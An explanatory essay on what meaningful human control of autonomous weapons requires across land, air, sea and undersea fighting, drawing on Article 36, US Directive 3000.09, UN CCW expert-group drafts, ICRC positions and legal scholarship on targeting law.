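# Meaningful human control of weapons on land, in the air, at sea and under water

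## What human control of a weapon means

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon for an attack to be truly their decision. A British campaign group introduced the phrase in 2013 out of concern about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets by themselves. Diplomats, lawyers and military officers have since argued about what would satisfy the demand, and the answer seems to vary with the kind of fighting.

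Soldiers break into a city flat where they expect to find enemy fighters. Somebody is standing in the hallway. The first soldier through the door has a fraction of a second to see whether that person is holding a weapon, and then fires or doesn't.

Aircraft attack a column of tanks and armoured carriers on a road. The crews are too far away to see any of the vehicles by eye. They know about the column from radar and an intelligence report, and the munitions they release steer themselves for the last part of their flight.

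A warship's radar picks up a missile coming in low over the water. Nobody has time to approve each shot, so the crew has switched the ship's guns to automatic, and an officer watches the screen, ready to turn them off.

The computer in a weapon on the seabed of a strait compares each passing sound with the engine noise of an enemy submarine. The crew that laid the weapon left nine days ago. Seawater blocks nearly all radio signals, so if a ceasefire began this morning, nobody could switch the weapon off.

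Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, wanted a definition of human control that was realistic on land, in the air, at sea and under water, settings that armed forces call domains. They warned that a definition made for soldiers storming a building would be of little use if it ignored how air forces attack enemy formations, and they doubted that it would win wide support. They also thought that states were unlikely to adopt any definition that outlawed weapons already in uncontroversial use.

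### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means choosing a particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Official definitions differ slightly. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, refers only to selecting and engaging. The *Rolling text* (2025) also includes identifying. It was produced by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and is also called the CCW expert group. Under that text, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Without that clause, almost no weapon would qualify, because somebody always sets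 some parameters.

An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target, such as a radar emission or an engine's sound. This doesn't require recent AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. The V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to pick out and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link.

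People often describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody chooses its targets or supervises it once it is active. The first two correspond roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons. The warship's crew is on the loop. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this kind, and some of these systems are decades old. Everyone is out of the loop for the seabed weapon. The aircrews are in the loop if somebody chose that particular column.

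A weapon's category depends on its operator's orders as well as its engineering, so the same hardware could move from one category to another if the orders changed. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack, which, as Just Security points out, puts the operator in the loop.

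### Control during the attack and control before it

For the four situations, it is more useful to distinguish between direct and prior control. Under direct control, a person approves, supervises or can stop the weapon while it selects and engages a target. Under prior control, a person limits the weapon before launch. The CCW expert group's draft lists the main limits: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements that the weapon may undertake by itself. Almost every weapon is under some prior control, and the seabed weapon is under prior control alone. In 2025, the group's chair asked governments whether prior control alone can ever be enough (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

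Control can begin even earlier, during design. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrast direct control with indirect control, meaning how far people can trust a system to perform as intended. Testing and certification build that trust long before anyone has identified an enemy. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a related point with an imaginary drone that asks its operator to authorise a strike on a vehicle about to enter a residential area. While the operator is still deciding, the drone fires with one second of its window left and kills six noncombatants. Besides asking whether the operator had control, Trabucco would ask about the developers and about the planner who had allowed the drone to strike without approval in remote areas.

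Control exercised in advance becomes outdated as time passes. We can measure this by the delay since the last human decision, which is the time between a person's last informed decision about an attack and the moment the weapon strikes. The delay is a fraction of a second in the flat and may be a few minutes for the aircraft. On the seabed, it has reached nine days and is still growing.

### The rules that people have to apply

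Delay matters because the law of armed conflict requires people to make judgements about facts, which can change in the meantime. The law's duties fall on states, the parties to a conflict and individuals. The CCW expert group's draft makes explicit that machines have no such duties, so someone must be able to carry them out.

Distinction is the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the military targets. A soldier may shoot a man firing from the window of a flat, but not the neighbour hiding in the kitchen. Lawyers separate objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only through their present use, purpose or location, such as a delivery van that the enemy has filled with ammunition. A sensor can recognise the shape of a tank far more easily than it can establish what a van is being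 used for.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a genuine military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. Many cases are harder to judge. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced "meaningful human control", explains in a note that nobody can say in general at what point the harm becomes excessive, that legal scholars and states disagree about what to weigh, and that the decision is a moral one.

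Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. If a pilot finds an armoured column passing through a village and could strike it just as well ten minutes later on an open road, the pilot should wait. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight"), meaning someone who has surrendered or is helpless through wounds, sickness or shipwreck. A tank gunner who climbs out with his hands up was a lawful target a minute earlier, and a munition launched then will still treat him as one unless it can recognise a surrender or somebody can call it off.

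### Where the phrase came from

The 2013 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons, was a reply to the UK government. A minister had told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had stated in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 objected that a promise of "human control" could cover both positions, since a human who merely set some parameters of the mission would satisfy it.

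The group asked for *meaningful* human control "over individual attacks" and listed three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to further attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

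The paper cited automatic weapons already in service, such as the anti-missile guns on ships. Defenders of these guns argue that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long the gun is switched on. This argument relies on control exercised in advance, and Article 36 objected mainly that British doctrine gave no guidance on where the limits of that control should lie.

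The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end, which left it unclear whether they meant control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack. The missing words make a large difference for the seabed weapon, because its crew controlled the device thoroughly until they laid it but have had no control over any attack since.

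Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed this idea into a framework for diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from two premises: that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without awareness or a clear grasp of what is going on, is not exercising substantive control.

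Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also acts entirely on information from machines. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether the shot is lawful. The person at the button is not in control because they lack this understanding, which does not require seeing the target with the naked eye.

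From these premises Roff and Moyes derive four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the setting; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. But a human must activate the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant, and must order each new attack. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law doesn't specify how far a single attack may extend in space or time, and they present the framework as a starting point for negotiation.

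Trabucco questions whether the phrase "meaningful human control" adds anything. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather the information that Article 36 asks for, that requiring a human to authorise every engagement removes the advantage of autonomy, and that accountability after the event does not change how a weapon behaves. She also notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. Article 36 agreed, but concluded that states should make the requirement explicit.

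### Three wordings

Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control", in its original form, requires a person to understand, start and answer for each individual attack. Governments have not settled on this phrase, and two other phrases are also in use.

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its Directive 3000.09 asks for weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment, but doesn't require them to control the weapon throughout. The phrase dates from the directive's 2012 version, a year before Article 36's paper, and the 2023 revision kept it. In 2026 the White House ordered another review. The directive doesn't apply to mines, so it doesn't cover a seabed weapon that counts as a mine.

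The UN drafts use the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning whatever form of judgement and control the weapon, setting and mission require to keep the weapon's use and effects within the law. The November 2024 draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, included a version of this term and a ban on using weapons that lacked such control. By December 2025 the experts' draft described the control as needed but had no separate ban on weapons without it. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked for an explicit ban and was willing to accept either the UN's term or "meaningful human control" so long as the substance was right. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the convention's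 member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules.

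## The definition suggested by soldiers clearing a building

The soldiers who break into the flat exercise the most complete form of human control. One person sees the target, decides what to do and fires, within a few seconds and a few metres.

The first soldier through the door sees a man in the hallway with something dark in his hand and has to judge who he is. If the object is a pistol and the man is raising it, he is a lawful target. If it is a phone, he probably lives there. If he drops a pistol and puts up his hands, he is surrendering, and nobody may attack him. Sometimes the soldier can't tell. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that the law requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a legitimate target to presume that he is not.

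The soldier then fires or holds fire. Nobody can call back a bullet, but at this range it arrives in about a hundredth of a second, so the man has no time to surrender before it hits. If he drops the pistol after the first shot, the soldier can stop firing. Later, the soldier has to account for the shooting to a commander, and perhaps to a court, and can't claim that somebody else picked the target.

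### Five requirements

If we turn these steps into requirements, an attack is under meaningful human control when a human:

1. perceives the particular target,
2. judges its status now,
3. authorises that engagement,
4. can stop it, and
5. answers for it.

The list is a reconstruction of what human control would mean if clearing a room were the model for every use of force, and no treaty defines control this way.

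Several published proposals come close to the list, however. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks control on a five-level scale. At the bottom, a program selects the target and attacks without human involvement. At the top, which Sharkey calls the ideal, a commander is fully aware of the target area at the time of a specific attack, can react to anything that has changed since the planning, takes an active part, has time to deliberate and can quickly call the attack off. This covers everything on the list except accountability for the attack. Article 36's 2013 proposal included accountability but did not require that anyone be able to stop an attack once it had begun. Roff and Moyes partly added this requirement with their "potential for timely intervention".

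Sharkey demands time to deliberate, but the soldier in the hallway has only a fraction of a second. The guidelines distinguish slow, deliberate reasoning from fast, automatic reasoning, in which people suppress doubt and invent intentions to fit a story. Someone who expects an attack, for example, may see people loading rakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. The soldier must rely largely on automatic reasoning, so by Sharkey's standard even this model of human control falls short of the ideal.

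Past human decisions to fire support the worry. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, American forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men carrying weapons. A weapon could therefore meet all five requirements and still regularly kill the wrong people.

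The requirements are more useful for settling who is responsible. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Ramos had relied on what the snipers reported seeing, so even in infantry combat "a human" can mean several people who depend on one another's reports.

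### What the hallway takes for granted

The five requirements suit the hallway because of three conditions that soldiers there hardly need to think about. The range is short, so the person who fires can also see the target. Events unfold slowly enough for a trained person to keep up. The decision and its effect are seconds apart at most, so a judgement about the target is still true when the bullet lands.

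The target is also a person, whose status depends largely on conduct and can change at any moment. A tank remains a military object whether its crew is fighting or asleep, so judging its status again just before each shot is less useful. Finally, civilians are close by, and the next person in the hallway may be one of them. This is the main reason for insisting that somebody look at each target individually.

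Scharre had warned with Horowitz against building a definition around this case, and drew a similar contrast in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Scharre told the diplomats there that autonomous weapons would probably appear first where there are few civilians, such as under water, in the air or in space, because it is so difficult to tell combatants from civilians on the ground. Films, Scharre said, had instead led people to imagine humanoid robots "stalking through villages".

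Ramos, taking the infantry's perspective, compares the sky, which is uncluttered and fairly predictable, with a street in a war zone, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and would welcome software that warns a platoon leader when reports contradict each other. But in close combat on the ground, Ramos wants people to keep deciding whether to kill.

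Armed forces already use autonomous weapons in roughly this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, finds that these weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, and that most operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. It also finds that these constraints are loosening.

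### Surrender and wounds

The case for a human decision on each target is strongest when the target could surrender or may already be wounded. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I treats people as hors de combat, and so protected from attack, if they surrender, are disabled by wounds or sickness, or are in the power of the opposing side, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies even if the attacker does not recognise their condition but should have.

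A machine has to establish all this from sensor readings. A wounded man lying on a floor and a gunman lying in ambush can have much the same shape and temperature. Sensors and image recognition have improved enormously since 2012, when Sharkey argued that a robot's sensors might show that something was a human but could reveal little else. Ramos credits the newest battlefield sensors with superhuman resolution. Interpreting what they record is harder. A raised hand might be a surrender, a wave to a comrade or the start of a throw, and a soldier uses what has happened in the past minute to tell which. The ICRC adds that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike, a problem that better recognition before launch can't fix.

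Some philosophers think the question is even harder, because the answer depends on who is attacking. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood imagine a tank brigade meeting an Iraqi platoon in the desert during the First Gulf War. The platoon has rifles but no radio and no weapon that could damage a tank. The Iraqis are healthy and haven't surrendered, but they can't affect the tanks or anyone else, so Umbrello and Wood argue that they are in the tanks' power and out of the fight. If friendly infantry were walking beside the tanks, the same platoon could kill some of the infantry and would be a lawful target.

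By the same reasoning, an autonomous Reaper drone flying alone might have to spare a company of fighters whose weapons can't reach it, but could attack them while protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground. Umbrello and Wood conclude that each autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard for when a soldier counts as hors de combat, and that the standard would have to change with the mission. An army fighting its way into a city may treat every enemy fighter as dangerous, at least to the residents. Once it holds the city, many more people are in its power, and districts may change hands from day to day.

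This is a generous reading of Article 41. Armies routinely bomb soldiers who cannot hit back, and almost nobody regards those soldiers as protected. An enemy may also lawfully attack a defenceless military supply train far from the front, and Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to this example. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about the Iraqi platoon. Even if they are right, their argument supports something looser than the five requirements. They want commanders to be able to quickly change the criteria a weapon uses to identify targets, which commanders could do without approving each shot.

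### Surrendering to robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to ground robots. In an account published in July 2025 and quoted by Defense One (2026), Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives hit a fortified Russian position. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the Russians inside said they were giving up. Drones led the survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner. In January 2026, three more Russians surrendered to a ground robot, the Droid TW-7.62, according to a post reproduced by Futurism.

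Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that a larger version of the Droid, armed with a 12.7mm machine gun, defended a road intersection against repeated assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position without any infantry, which he called a first in the war. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not specify the operation, and the brigade's account from nine months earlier describes a very similar capture. Zelenskyy also said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. Relatively few of these can have been assaults, since the robots mainly carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines.

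People were operating most of these machines. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that operators mostly drive them remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that any autonomy they have tends to be for specific tasks, such as highlighting identified enemy positions. The Droid at the intersection had a remote operator, who received targeting data in real time from drones overhead.

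An operator with a good video feed can meet all five requirements from several kilometres away. The operator sees a particular soldier, judges whether he is surrendering, decides whether to fire, can stop, and can answer for the result. A working connection to the room therefore matters more than being in it. But RAND notes that jamming, bad weather or terrain can interrupt a radio link, while a cable limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it. An operator who loses the link can no longer see the target or call off the attack, which gives armies a reason to want robots that can carry on alone.

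### When a requirement amounts to a ban

If a robot did carry on alone, no improvement in its software would bring it within the five requirements. The reasoning is short:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.
- A weapon is under meaningful human control only if a human decides on each engagement as it happens.
- Nobody may use a weapon that is not under meaningful human control.
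- Therefore, nobody may use an autonomous weapon system.

The conclusion follows from the premises and would hold even for a machine that recognised surrender better than any soldier. Wood (2026) calls such a requirement a "ban in disguise". Every autonomous weapon fails it by definition, although it looks like a test that a good enough weapon could pass.

Some campaigners have openly linked the requirement of human control to a ban on autonomous weapons. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as writing in 2016 that only a ban could effectively guarantee human control over individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre had already observed that many supporters of a ban favoured the requirement because they expected autonomous weapons to fail to meet it. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that the two demands might be called "two sides of the same coin" but sees a real difference between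 them. A ban prohibits a category of weapon, whereas a requirement of control obliges people to keep control of the use of force. Under such a requirement, an army could keep a robot that could attack by itself, as long as an operator decided on every engagement.

Wood's more damaging objection is that the ban would cover too much. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and shoot it down before the crew could react. Nobody decides on each engagement, so a strict requirement would outlaw these systems along with the guns that defend ships against missiles, which very few people want. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) support human control but think milder forms of it may be enough for certain defensive weapons.

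One answer is to accept the ban but confine it to weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes. It wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, as well as any whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under effective human supervision and within limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the presence of civilians. The ICRC's earlier report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* called the type of target perhaps the most important factor in an ethical assessment. The ICRC also cites the precedent of anti-personnel landmines, which governments first restricted and later banned altogether by treaty.

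This answer deals well with the objection about defensive weapons. If a human must decide on each engagement only when the target is a person, the rule covers the man in the hallway, but a tank can still shoot down rockets automatically. It works because it gives up on a single definition for all weapons. It also depends on a clear distinction between attacking people and attacking objects, which is hard to draw when the object is a tank with people inside.

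### Artillery and anti-tank weapons

Much of the fighting on land is very different from the hallway. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates 20 kilometres away. The crew never sees the target, and nobody can stop an ordinary shell during its flight of about a minute. If a forward observer is watching, the crew and the observer can together meet most of the requirements until the gun fires. If the crew is working from an hour-old report, nobody is perceiving the target or judging its status at the time of firing. Yet armies have fired artillery this way for more than a century, and hardly anyone would say the guns were out of human control.

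Wood uses artillery, anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles to argue that control doesn't have to be direct or simultaneous with the attack to be meaningful. The examples are not equally good, because only the mine shows people accepting a weapon that finds its own target. A gun crew chooses where its shell will land. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, but, as Scharre told the diplomats in 2015, a person has normally launched it at a specific target. Nobody chooses the vehicle that sets off an anti-tank mine, and the ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

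Weapons that release several warheads make it hard even to count the decisions. If each warhead hits a different vehicle, a commander who gave one order may have made one attack or a dozen. Wood points out that "attack" in the law of armed conflict can refer to a larger combined effort, so a rule about individual attacks does not automatically require a decision for every strike.

Wood also describes an anti-tank weapon that searches for targets using radar and sensors for sound and ground vibration. It can reliably distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or would launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still in the fields. Nobody would perceive the particular tank it destroyed. The commander would instead have judged the place and time, assuming that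 no farmer would be working late.

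## Air attack on an enemy formation: what counts as the target

Radar shows the crews attacking the armoured column from the air about thirty vehicles heading south on a road. An intelligence report describes them as an enemy tank battalion, and a commander orders an attack on the battalion. The crews never decide whether to attack a particular tank. By the standard in the hallway example, this isn't human control, because no human perceives the particular target. But few people would call the attack uncontrolled, and the same is true of artillery fired at map coordinates.

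Several people share the decision about what counts as a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO staffs narrow a pool of candidates in stages. They locate and describe each one, check the intelligence behind it, confirm that it is a lawful target and rank it against the others. Whoever carries out the attack must then make a positive identification, confirming that the object ahead is the approved target. A column that turns up unexpectedly goes through a faster and less detailed version of this process.

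The pilot's part in an attack can be small. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, writes that fighter pilots on missions against pre-selected targets check that their weapons hold the right coordinates and seem to be working, and then drop them. An Italian air force general told Saxon that the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission are responsible for making sure the target is the right one.

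Groups are also easy to misjudge. In April 1999, NATO pilots over Kosovo attacked a convoy near Djakovica that they took for Serbian military vehicles. Many of the vehicles were tractors carrying refugees, and about 70 civilians died. The pilots had watched the convoy and chosen to attack it, so a rule requiring a human to select the group would not have prevented the deaths.

### An object, a group or a class

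A person who orders an air attack may choose a particular object, a particular group of objects, or a class of objects from which the weapon will select a target.

With a guided bomb, someone decides to attack a particular object. The American JDAM kit steers a bomb to coordinates somebody has entered, and the bomb will land there even if a tank that was there has driven off. A HARM missile, fired at a radar the operator has already identified, follows the radar's emissions and so hits more accurately. Sari doesn't count either weapon as selecting a target, because neither chooses between possible targets.

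The CBU-105, an American bomb for use against armoured columns, leaves more of the choice of targets to the machine. It releases ten canisters with four warheads each, and every warhead searches the ground below it for the heat of a vehicle. A person chooses the column but does not decide which of its vehicles to hit.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operators choose the area and specify the target only by type of radar. Sari explains that the drone compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match without further confirmation. The operators may not know whether the area contains a radar at all. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is to launch the weapon, and that nobody makes a judgement about the target.

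People disagree about where autonomy begins in this series. In a 2019 paper, Article 36 distinguished weapons that strike a place and time specified by a commander from weapons that strike a "what", meaning anything that produces the right sensor readings. It listed sensor-fuzed anti-armour weapons in the second group. The CBU-105 bomb is one of these, so it belongs in the same group as Harpy. The UN expert group has since drawn a distinction that puts the two weapons in different groups.

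### The formation in the UN text

In September 2026, the CCW expert group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted sentence, which refers to weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to kill people without intervention by a human operating it, but the description applies even if a particular attack kills nobody.

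That sentence alone might cover the CBU-105, but the negotiators added an exception during 2026. In the June draft, which Sari quotes, a system fell outside the description if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system". "Group of targets" was loose, since it could mean all the tanks in a province. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria supported inserting "specific" before "group". Another delegation opposed a proposal that would have required the personnel to determine the moment of engagement as well. According to another United Nations transcript, it thought the important thing was who determined the target.

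A few hours before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record what the group understood by "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the personnel must have determined the grouping themselves, and gave the example of "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they have only named a category and the system determines which members of that category to attack, the exception doesn't apply and the system still counts as autonomous.

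So when an aircrew drops a CBU-105 on a column it has identified, the weapon is not autonomous in the UN sense, even though software chooses which vehicles to hit. Harpy is autonomous because nobody has identified the radars it attacks. A treaty that used this description would regulate Harpy and leave the attack on the column to the ordinary law of armed conflict. The United States has drawn a similar line since 2012. Its directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

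The exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph. The chair also said that the description depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended, but the exception depends on what the personnel did before a particular attack. A munition that could search for any tank in a district might therefore count as autonomous when its operators send it to search, but not when they aim it at a battalion they have found.

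Networks of sensors and software raise a further difficulty. According to EJIL: Talk!, one sensor may spot a candidate target, a program elsewhere may process the data, and a weapon somewhere else may strike, with the combination changing from attack to attack. Suppose a program marks thirty dots on a radar picture as a formation and an officer accepts the suggestion in two seconds. The chair's explanation doesn't settle whether the personnel have "themselves determined" the group. That should depend on whether the officer had the information and time to reject the suggestion, which is what Article 36 was asking about in 2013.

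### The same column in a town

Suppose the column stops for the night in a small town. The tanks park at the eastern edge, the command vehicle is behind a school, and the fuel lorries stand near the market, several hundred metres from the tanks.

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several military objectives as a single one if they are clearly separated and distinct and lie in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. On the open road, the commander could treat the column as one target and spread bombs along its length. In the town, bombing everything between the tanks and the market would be unlawful, even though every vehicle is still a lawful target and belongs to the same battalion.

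The Protocol does not specify how far apart objectives must be to count as "clearly separated". The American delegation at the drafting conference took the words to mean at least far enough apart for an attacker to strike the objectives separately. On that reading, the area that an attacker may lawfully treat as a single target shrinks as weapons become more precise, so an air force that can hit one parked lorry has little justification for treating a neighbourhood as the target.

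A munition that aimed at each vehicle separately would be a harder case. Since it would drop nothing on the houses in between, it arguably wouldn't treat the vehicles as a single objective. But the expected civilian harm would still differ greatly from strike to strike. Hitting the tanks at the edge of town might endanger no civilians, whereas a burning fuel lorry could destroy the market. A commander who approved an attack on "the battalion" as a whole would have skipped the most important judgement, which is how much harm each strike could do to civilians. The commander might need to have the munition programmed to exclude the lorries.

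The UN exception does not account for this difference, because the battalion is a formation that personnel have identified whether it is on the road or in the town. A definition of human control would have to be more demanding. One decision about the whole column may be enough on the empty road, but in the town a person needs to consider each vehicle, or at least each cluster of vehicles.

### How a group becomes a class

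The commander's knowledge of the column also goes out of date. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compares this with archery. An expert archer waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, but the wind can still change while the arrow is in the air. Devitt argues that control over a projectile depends on the delay after the human decision and on what could change during it.

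If a target moves at speed *v* for time *t* after it was last seen, it can be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)². A person walking at 1.5 metres per second for one second could be anywhere within about 7 square metres, roughly the size of the hallway. A column driving at 30 km/h for 20 minutes could be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, almost the area of Malta.

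Because the time is squared, doubling the delay quadruples the area. This matters most when the weapon cannot reliably recognise its target. Take the anti-tank weapon from Wood's example, which mistakes bulldozers and large farm vehicles for tanks, and suppose that the countryside contains one such vehicle for every 10 square kilometres. The number of false targets in the circle grows as follows:

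| Delay since the last sighting | Farthest distance at 30 km/h | Possible area | Farm vehicles and bulldozers inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 0.8 km² | 0.08 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 20 km² | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 31 |

After one minute, the circle probably contains only the column. After 20 minutes, it contains about as many farm vehicles and bulldozers as there are vehicles in the column. The commander has still ordered an attack on a particular battalion, but a weapon that searches the whole circle will attack anything resembling a tank, so in practice the target is now a class of objects rather than a particular group. Sari notes a similar shift with homing missiles. A missile that locks on after launch is normally meant for a target the operator has in mind, but it may attack any member of a class if the operator lets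 it search widely enough.

These figures are upper limits. Lorries keep to roads, and tanks often do too. On a single road without junctions, the column must be somewhere along a 20-kilometre stretch. A drone following the column would remove almost all uncertainty about its position. The commander can also confine the weapon to a small area and accept that it may find no target there.

More importantly, the formula covers only position. If the column parks, *v* is zero and so is the area, however long the delay. But in those 20 minutes, refugees may gather around the vehicles for protection, or the crews may put up white flags. Tracking software can keep a munition pointed at the right tank while nobody notices either change.

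### What the weapon recognises

A weapon that chooses within a group or a class attacks whatever fits its target profile, which may not be what its designers intended. Article 36 uses landmines as an example. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kilograms. The designers meant to target people and vehicles, but the spring in a mine responds only to weight, so a dog may set off the anti-personnel mine and a farmer's cart the anti-vehicle mine.

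Every profile has some version of this mismatch. A weapon with a narrow profile will fail to attack real targets that look slightly unusual. If the profile is broad, the weapon will also attack other things, and the commander has to compensate by choosing the place and time more carefully. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander may intend it only for armoured vehicles, but on a road with civilian traffic it could cause serious civilian harm. The commander cannot sensibly estimate that harm without knowing that civilian cars fit the profile.

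This also complicates the legal duty to verify targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is a military objective. A person who has chosen a particular object can check it before launch. Sari argues that nobody can complete the check at launch when the target is a class of objects, because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will hit, and nobody yet knows which one that is. The proportionality judgement must also wait, since it presupposes a verified target. Sari contrasts this with the ICRC's view, which suggests that the operator must complete verification before launching. If both are right, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully use a weapon like Harpy without already knowing a great deal about every radar in the area.

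The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because other objects can lose their military status between the decision to attack and the strike. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target, and then return it to its usual route. A weapon launched while the bus was carrying soldiers could hit it when it is full of civilians. A tank is far less likely to become a protected civilian object in that time.

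Earlier UN drafts had contained this limit. The negotiators then removed it, and in August 2026 the ICRC asked them to put it back.

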